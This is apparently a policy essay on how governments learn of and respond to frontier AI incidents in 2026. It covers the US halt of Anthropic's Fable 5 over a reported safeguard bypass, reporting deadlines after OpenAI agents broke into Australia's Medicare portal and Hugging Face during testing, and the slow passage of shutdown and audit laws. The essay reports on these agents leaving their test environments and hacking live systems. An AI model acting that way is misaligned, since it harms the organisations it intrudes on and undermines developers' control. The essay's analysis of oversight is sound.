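The government was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic accepted that Amazon had found a bypass but disputed that it mattered much. Anthropic tested other models, including several weaker ones, and they found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. It also said that no tester had discovered a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

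Anthropic also argued that the bypass had only unlocked routine defensive work. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a small failure would still leave the dangerous ones blocked. If Anthropic is right, Amazon's researchers only got through requests within that margin.

According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the same finding enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration published no evidence that would let outsiders choose between these accounts. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in its version, and the most useful outside opinion also comes through Anthropic. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When a congresswoman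 asked Kessler who had assessed the danger, he named CAISI.

On balance, the public evidence favours Anthropic on this particular bypass. It doesn't rule out that officials had information they couldn't disclose, for example about the suspected Chinese access.

### Eighteen days offline

Officials spent about a day on the warning before they issued the order, then two and a half weeks working out with Anthropic how to respond to it, so most of the assessment came after the decision. Acting first can be sensible when the danger is urgent and the order is easy to reverse, but users go without the model while officials check whether they were right.

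Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would use it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

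By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to The Indian Express (2026), which relays a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". No regulation required that last commitment. Evidently, a government that can switch off a product without publishing the conditions for restoring it can obtain concessions that go well beyond the original fault.

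*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) shows how little outsiders knew about those conditions. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the order, who would decide, and by when. They also asked whether less restricted models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed the 2018 act required.

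The total harm to users is hard to estimate. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but its older models stayed online, and most customers could presumably use those instead. TechSpot reports that Legion claimed every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, which seems doubtful given that the product had been on sale for only three days. The evidence of harm is more convincing for organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems, including some in allied countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted those allies' cyber capabilities, even though the order was meant to improve security.

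The halt also weakened foreign confidence in American AI. The administration was running a programme to promote AI exports at the time, and participating companies would have to plan for losing part of their technology to a government decision, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

### The government's defence

Administration officials said export controls were a last resort. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays Politico's account of tense calls between Dario Amodei and senior officials, who believed Amazon's findings were proof enough and were not persuaded by his arguments. By that account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by withdrawing Fable 5 for repairs. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to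 CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, Anthropic replied that officials gave it an ultimatum without technical details and never really asked it to cooperate.

Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a Republican member asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

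The government's strongest argument, which it made less often, was probably that waiting or publishing details of the bypass could have helped attackers. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, each extra day of discussion would have given them another day with the model. This justifies keeping the technique secret. But Commerce also didn't publish the standard for imposing or lifting the order, though that standard would have been of no use to an attacker.

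Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a response between those two extremes. An order restricting only Fable 5's cybersecurity answers might have been one such response, although officials would have needed time to design it.

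### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The Garante was concerned about privacy rather than hacking, and cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks.

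The Garante also used an existing power, since European data protection law lets regulators temporarily ban data processing. But it published the order with its reasons, and in April it published a list of changes OpenAI had to make by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after 29 days. The full investigation ended only in December 2024, with a fine that OpenAI said it would appeal.

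Italy's order lasted longer than the American one and came four months after ChatGPT's launch. But OpenAI knew after about two weeks what it had to do, and users elsewhere kept their access. The Garante published its reasons and still acted urgently. Publishing them may have been easier in a privacy case, where the evidence contained nothing an attacker could use.

### A request to OpenAI, and a standing threat

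On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. It had shown the model's abilities to the government beforehand and delayed the full public launch at the government's request, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mind the testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

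The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline. Such a request can delay a release without a letter, a legal basis or a court case. It leaves even less of a public record than the order to Anthropic did.

Officials have since described export controls as a way to make AI companies cooperate. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward under the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that the industry had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer didn't use the scheme. On 19 October, Stan reported that Michael, by then a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, considered export controls an appropriate way to keep companies in line. One industry adviser had told Axios in June that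 the order halting the model might be a one-off. That now looks less likely, at least for companies that the administration regards as uncooperative.

The Cato Institute, which welcomed September's voluntary accord, objects to this use of export controls. It points out that the government doesn't have to publish its reasons, meet a threshold or offer an appeal, and it fears that a future president could punish a company for its political views. One of Anthropic's customers sued within 11 days, so Cato overstates the problem when it claims that this leaves a company no way to turn to the courts. But a lawsuit is a slow remedy for an order that lasts 18 days, which is one reason some proposals for a dedicated shutdown power would bar officials from using other laws instead.

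## How long does it take officials to learn of a dangerous incident?

A week after the US government halted Fable 5, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. American lawmakers have focused on the second delay, with reporting deadlines that range from 48 hours to 15 days. But these deadlines start only once the developer knows of an incident, and several of the rules probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach.

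### The Medicare breach

The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords.

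The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
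| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers hear of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

The agent broke in while it was still 18 June in the United States, so the gap between the breach and the email is 84 days counting from the American date.

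Discovery took about two-thirds of that time. OpenAI found the June breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It was doing the review because its agents' July attack on Hugging Face had become public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Without the July attack, OpenAI might have found the June breach much later, or never.

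The email then went to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff spent the next working days checking the claim and rated the incident "low" in impact. They had reason for that rating, since the data weren't sensitive and they could fix the portal. But because they treated the breach as an ordinary software flaw, they didn't tell the AI Safety Institute, which would have been concerned with the agent's behaviour. The institute heard only after one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

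If taking the portal offline counts as the response, the response came less than six days after the email. This protected Medicare but did not restrict OpenAI.

### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. His main explanation for the delay was that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts.

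The first explanation is understandable, but it doesn't justify a four-week delay. A short message on 12 August would have let Services Australia take the portal offline that month. Instead, anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it. Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even if it didn't fully understand what had happened.

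He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. If a national government's health agency can miss an intrusion for nearly three months, officials can't rely on victims to report incidents that developers don't disclose. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took actions that nobody intended.

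OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. Anthropic said it would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". It had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

Officials had their own reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI was publishing other incidents on a timetable of 6 or 12 business days, and asked whether this one would be included. The agency's security chief later wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose anything about the breach without mutual consent. The prime minister revealed the breach in late September. A duty to tell the government therefore doesn't ensure that the public hears quickly, so public disclosure probably needs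 its own deadline.

### What the reporting rules require

California's main law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), sets a 15-day reporting deadline. CalMatters reports that in November a panel advising the state's governor recommended cutting it to 48 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would set a national deadline alongside its shutdown powers. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would also require independent evaluators to report, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report.

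| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | What counts | Who receives the report | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent danger | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Only the deception |
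| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | The developer becomes aware of the incident | Resisting shutdown; hiding abilities or actions from monitoring; loss of control; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | The secretary of homeland security | Yes, except in structured testing |
| Anthropic's draft (evaluator's duty) | 72 hours | The evaluator completes its assessment | An imminent risk of catastrophic harm from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading control | The Commerce Department | Only if they point to such a risk |
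| California panel (proposal) | 48 hours | Presumably discovery, as now | More than SB 53 covers | Presumably the same office | Possibly |

SB 53 and Anthropic's draft define "catastrophic" in nearly the same way, as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers 2 days from learning of their model's involvement to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the EU's AI Office, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Of these rules, the code comes closest to setting the shortest deadlines for incidents that leave officials the least time to act.

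Several of the American proposals may change before they become law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would also override state rules on reporting critical incidents, so it would replace SB 53's deadline. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers only reporting. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 June, six days after the Medicare breach, when the breach was still unknown.

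### Would they have covered Medicare?

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent did this. If the panel's proposal changed only the reporting deadline, a similar breach would still go unreported.

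These definitions are partly the result of lobbying. A California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53's supporters had narrowed various definitions to address opponents' concerns, and had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Narrow definitions spare developers and officials a great deal of paperwork, but they exclude the incidents that could warn officials before anybody dies.

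The federal Kill Switch bill has a broader definition, which covers a model that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt. But it exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) OpenAI said the Australian breaches happened while it was evaluating a model. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which an agent on a live government server has left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that the exemption applied. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption once a model reaches any system outside the test.

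Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

### The days before discovery

Suppose each deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and reported it on the last day allowed.

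| Deadline after discovery | Government hears on | Days after the breach | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 | 0 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 | 14 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | 26 |
| 48 hours | 14 August | 56 | 27 |
| Immediate | 12 August | 54 | 29 |

If the reporting deadline had been 48 hours instead of 15 days, the government would have heard on day 56 rather than day 69. If OpenAI had instead noticed the breach within a day and then used all 15 days to report it, the government would have heard on day 16.

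OpenAI's later experience supports this. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. When another agent hacked a system in New South Wales, OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours. The company itself reported this single case, and an alarm can only catch conduct its designers anticipated. Still, the improvement came without any change in the law.

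A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also weakens developers' incentive to look for incidents. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about two days of that search, and a developer that never finds an incident hasn't missed the deadline. The law partly compensates by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so a developer that promises little monitoring isn't required to do much.

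Legislators could require live monitoring of any agent that can reach the internet, and set a minimum period for keeping the logs. They could also count the reporting deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. That rule would be harder to apply, because officials and companies would argue about what competent monitoring would have caught. A monitoring duty seems the better first step, since an inspector can check that monitoring is in place before anything goes wrong.

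### Employees, evaluators and government testers

Officials can learn of a dangerous incident from someone other than the developer. Amazon, a competitor, gave the warning about Fable 5 in June, but governments can't count on competitors for such warnings.

**Employees** can report a danger as soon as they learn of it, without waiting for the company's investigation. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and normally share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have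 punished them anyway.

But the protection has gaps. It leaves out most of a company's other employees, and the California panel wants to add contractors and former employees. Employees would also find it hard to present the breach of a statistics portal as a catastrophic risk. Most importantly, employees can only report what somebody in the company has noticed, so in the Medicare case they could have shortened the last 29 days but probably not the first 54.

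Independent evaluators might help officials discover incidents if they have continuing access. Under the California proposal, licensed evaluators would assess models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. That would avoid redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's assessment.

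An evaluator that visits a few times a year would still have missed an intrusion that lasted about an hour in June. Most outsiders also couldn't afford to search the logs themselves, because OpenAI used around 7,000 dedicated processors for its own review. Evaluators could more realistically test the developer's monitoring, for example by staging a harmless breach and timing how long the alarm takes. The deadline in Anthropic's draft also leaves room for delay, because it is counted from when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that suspects a danger in week one could lawfully report it in week ten.

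Another difficulty is that auditors depend on the laboratories for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that this puts auditors under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, which would leave that pressure in place. The California panel suggests that state officials could assign evaluators to companies and revoke the licence of any evaluator that loses its independence.

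**Government testing before release** shows officials what a model can do, which may prepare them for an incident. It wouldn't have revealed this one, because the agent ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Testing shortly before launch comes too late to catch harm during training. Some Australian security agencies want frontier companies to train models in Australia, partly to gain "access and influence" over them. That could help officials learn of incidents during training, but only if they had a right to see the logs as well as access to the data centre.

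### Would faster reports be worse ones?

A developer that must report within 48 hours may not yet know which model was responsible, what it reached or whether the alarm was false. Officials could act on a vague report and do harm, as some people think they did with Fable 5. They could also receive so many minor reports that they miss a serious one. The Medicare email sat in an inbox for a day and a half even though officials were not overloaded with reports.

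Cybersecurity law deals with incomplete information by requiring reports in stages. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers operators of important services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. SB 53 more simply lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more. An early warning needs only the few facts a victim needs first, such as which system the model reached and whether it is still there. OpenAI had known of the breach for at least four weeks before Services Australia began confirming the weakness, which took five days. A less detailed notice in August might have taken longer to confirm, but Services Australia could have started four weeks sooner.

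Australian organisations reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to the Australian National Audit Office. That is about three a day from businesses and government together. Frontier AI developers would probably send fewer reports, because there are only a few of them. A single backlog could still produce many, as OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations show. The number of reports depends more on how an incident is defined than on the deadline, because a shorter deadline mainly adds false alarms that a developer would have ruled out with more time.

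The same scheme shows that a legal duty can achieve little on its own. Services Australia reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to the audit cited in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI, which apparently had no such duty, took about 29 days to tell Services Australia. A short reporting deadline for frontier AI would therefore need somebody to enforce it, and reports would need two levels of urgency so that staff read those about dangerous incidents first.

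From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised summary of SB 53 incident reports, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because the law leaves out most near misses and developers can't report incidents they haven't found.

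## Why does it take so long to turn a warning into binding law?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face. A bill to require shutdown controls reached Congress two days after OpenAI admitted the break-in, but four months later it was still in its first committee. Part of such a delay comes from steps every law must go through. In this case, a larger part seems to come from politicians who didn't want a law or couldn't agree on one, and a faster procedure wouldn't have changed their minds.

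### Congress after the Hugging Face breach

During an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* recounts. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, day 0 in the table.

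| Date | Event | Days since OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says that its agents were responsible | 0 |
| 23 July | House members introduce two bills on frontier AI | 2 |
| By 11 September | A senator opens an inquiry into OpenAI | 52 at most |
| 18 September | The House's last working week before the election ends | 59 |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | 105 |
| 26 November | The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee | 128 |
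| 3 January 2027 | This Congress ends and its unpassed bills lapse | 166 |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The breach had become public only two days earlier, which is hardly enough time to draft such a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party, so they had most likely started before then.

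The other bill of that day, the FRONTIER Act, certainly began earlier. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a draft under another name by 4 June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it. The bill would require audits and incident reports.

By mid-September, the House had one week left before it broke for the election campaign (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Committees had finished with them, so they were waiting for House leaders to schedule a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson had said on 13 September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

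Other bills never get that far. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu co-sponsors, went to a House committee in May 2025. Eighteen months later, the committee hadn't held a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. The committee stage has no deadline, so a chair who dislikes a bill or has other priorities can leave it there.

A bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate, which was no further along. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing close to ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

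Inquiries started sooner than votes because a single senator or agency can open an inquiry. Axios reported that by 11 September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating several AI laboratories. Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it can't count as a response. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) mentions that California took OpenAI to court over the attack. A lawsuit under existing law can punish a company for a breach, but it gives officials no new power to prevent another.

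Lieu argued on 9 November that Congress could still pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. If it doesn't, he and Moran will have to reintroduce the bill after 3 January. This might be only a small setback, since the bill hasn't left its first committee and Lieu will then hold the fourth-highest post in the House Democratic leadership.

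But the new Democratic majorities aren't large enough to make law alone. Lau and colleagues put them at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's right to prolong debate indefinitely. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

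### From a veto to a 30-day deadline in California

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and to keep a means of shutting their models down. Several of those developers fiercely opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

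The next year he signed SB 53, which *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes as a pared-down version of the vetoed bill. SB 53 left out the audits and the shutdown requirement.

Newsom returned to both ideas on 18 September 2026, 59 days after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. He ordered state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including a shutdown requirement. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the order didn't itself require developers to install anything. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm.

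California's governor published the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reprints the announcement, lists state-set safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November he asked lawmakers to pass a law within 30 days, before he leaves office.

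The legislative calendar made this almost impossible. California's legislature had held its last regular votes on 31 August, when it passed dozens of AI and privacy bills. Its two-year session formally ended on 30 November, a week after Newsom's request, and all pending bills expired. According to Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature quoted in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the new members meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Newsom could call a special session before then, but Micheli thought it unlikely that lawmakers would meet.

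Newsom changed course on 1 December. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on his report, and that the following week he would issue another executive order letting agencies start preparing to carry out the new laws before the legislature passes them. This could save months if the final laws resemble the drafts. If lawmakers change the drafts heavily, the agencies will have to redo some of the work.

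Becerra calls Newsom's report a starting point and says he intends to "move quickly" on standards, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Newsom expects the new administration to succeed, but "five, six months later" than he would like. That delay is shorter than the more than two years since he vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed the bill, developers would probably already have a legal duty to be able to shut down their largest models, though the state would still lack some of the powers he now wants.

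### When a law still needs rules

Even after a federal law passes, companies often have nothing to obey until an agency writes the details into a final rule and that rule takes effect. The agency normally has to consult the public before issuing the rule, a step the Commerce Department avoided in June by sending Anthropic a letter.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a cautionary example. The proposed rule would require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Most of the dates below come from Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* and Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

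| Date | Step | Months since signing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | The president signs the act | 0 |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule | 25 |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the deadline set by the act | 43 |
| May 2026 | CISA misses its own first target | 50 |
| September 2026 | CISA misses its second target | 54 |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sends the final rule for White House review | 55 |
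| Early 2027 | The rule probably takes effect | 58 or more |

Public consultation explains only part of the delay. Nearly half of it came before the public could comment on a proposal, because CISA took 25 months to publish one. CISA blamed the volume of comments for part of the later delay. It also planned public meetings for March and April 2026, but had to move them to June because funding for its parent department, Homeland Security, had lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings.

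The AI Kill Switch Act would give the same department 90 days to write its rules. CISA has already spent about 18 times as long on the cyber rule. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CISA expects its rule to cover about 316,000 organisations. Perhaps five companies build frontier models, and the department could presumably work much faster if it only had to consult them.

But the number of companies may matter less than how hard the terms are to define. *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan notes that four years after the 2022 act, officials still hadn't settled which cyber incidents companies must report, and she expects the same trouble with frontier AI. Experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, so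 an agency can't finish a rule about either, however short its deadline.

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by writing the definitions into the statute. SB 53 did so, and its duties started on 1 January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it. But its definition of a reportable incident did not cover most of the incidents that occurred the following summer. An agency could have corrected the definition by issuing a new rule. Because the definition is in the statute, California now has to pass another law to correct it.

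Agencies can also act faster by issuing an interim rule, which takes effect before the usual consultation is complete. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department used one on 16 November to close a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. So federal rulemaking doesn't always take years, at least where the government already has broad powers, as it does over export controls.

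### Start dates and lawsuits

Even laws that need no agency rule usually take effect some time after they pass. Tam's *United States* gives the dates for two states that followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

The Illinois audits start at least 17 months after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will be able to manage tasks about 20 times as long by then. Any list of dangers that the first auditors prepare today will probably be out of date by the time they start.

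Some of the wait has a practical purpose. Companies need time to set up the required procedures, and Khan points out that the United States doesn't yet have a body of certified assessors for frontier AI. California began to build one in September, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. If Illinois required audits next month, its developers might struggle to find competent auditors. But incident reports don't need an outside auditor, so legislators could have that requirement take effect much earlier.

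Companies may also sue. On 10 September Newsom signed AB 1709, a law against addictive features in children's social media. Lawmakers had already dropped a complete ban on users under 16, but Meta, Google and TikTok each sued within weeks, according to California Political Review's *15 new laws Californians must start following in 2027* (2026). A lawsuit doesn't suspend a law unless a judge orders it, but it leaves companies and officials unsure whether the law will survive.

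Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's objection that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

### Who should write the rules?

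The most persistent obstacle to a federal law is a dispute over whether it should override, or "preempt", the laws that states have already passed. Technology companies want a single set of national rules, while many state politicians and safety advocates fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Some Republicans also objected, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal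 regulation would override some state laws. The order and the proposed policy statement are not statutes, and EPIC argues that the president and the commission cannot preempt state law without one.

The industry's case for preempting state AI laws is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The group's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

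Its president, Matt Schruers, made a more convincing argument at a Washington event on 1 December. He said some state online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. Conflicts like this could be especially expensive for small companies, which might withdraw from some states.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes a three-year freeze on state AI laws like the one in the June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At a doubling time of four months, three years would span nine doublings.

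Khan warns that preemption can take effect the day a law passes, while federal standards and testing methods may take years to build. Until they are ready, companies would be under no working state or federal law. SB 53 is already in force, so California would lose existing duties in exchange for future ones. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal system works.

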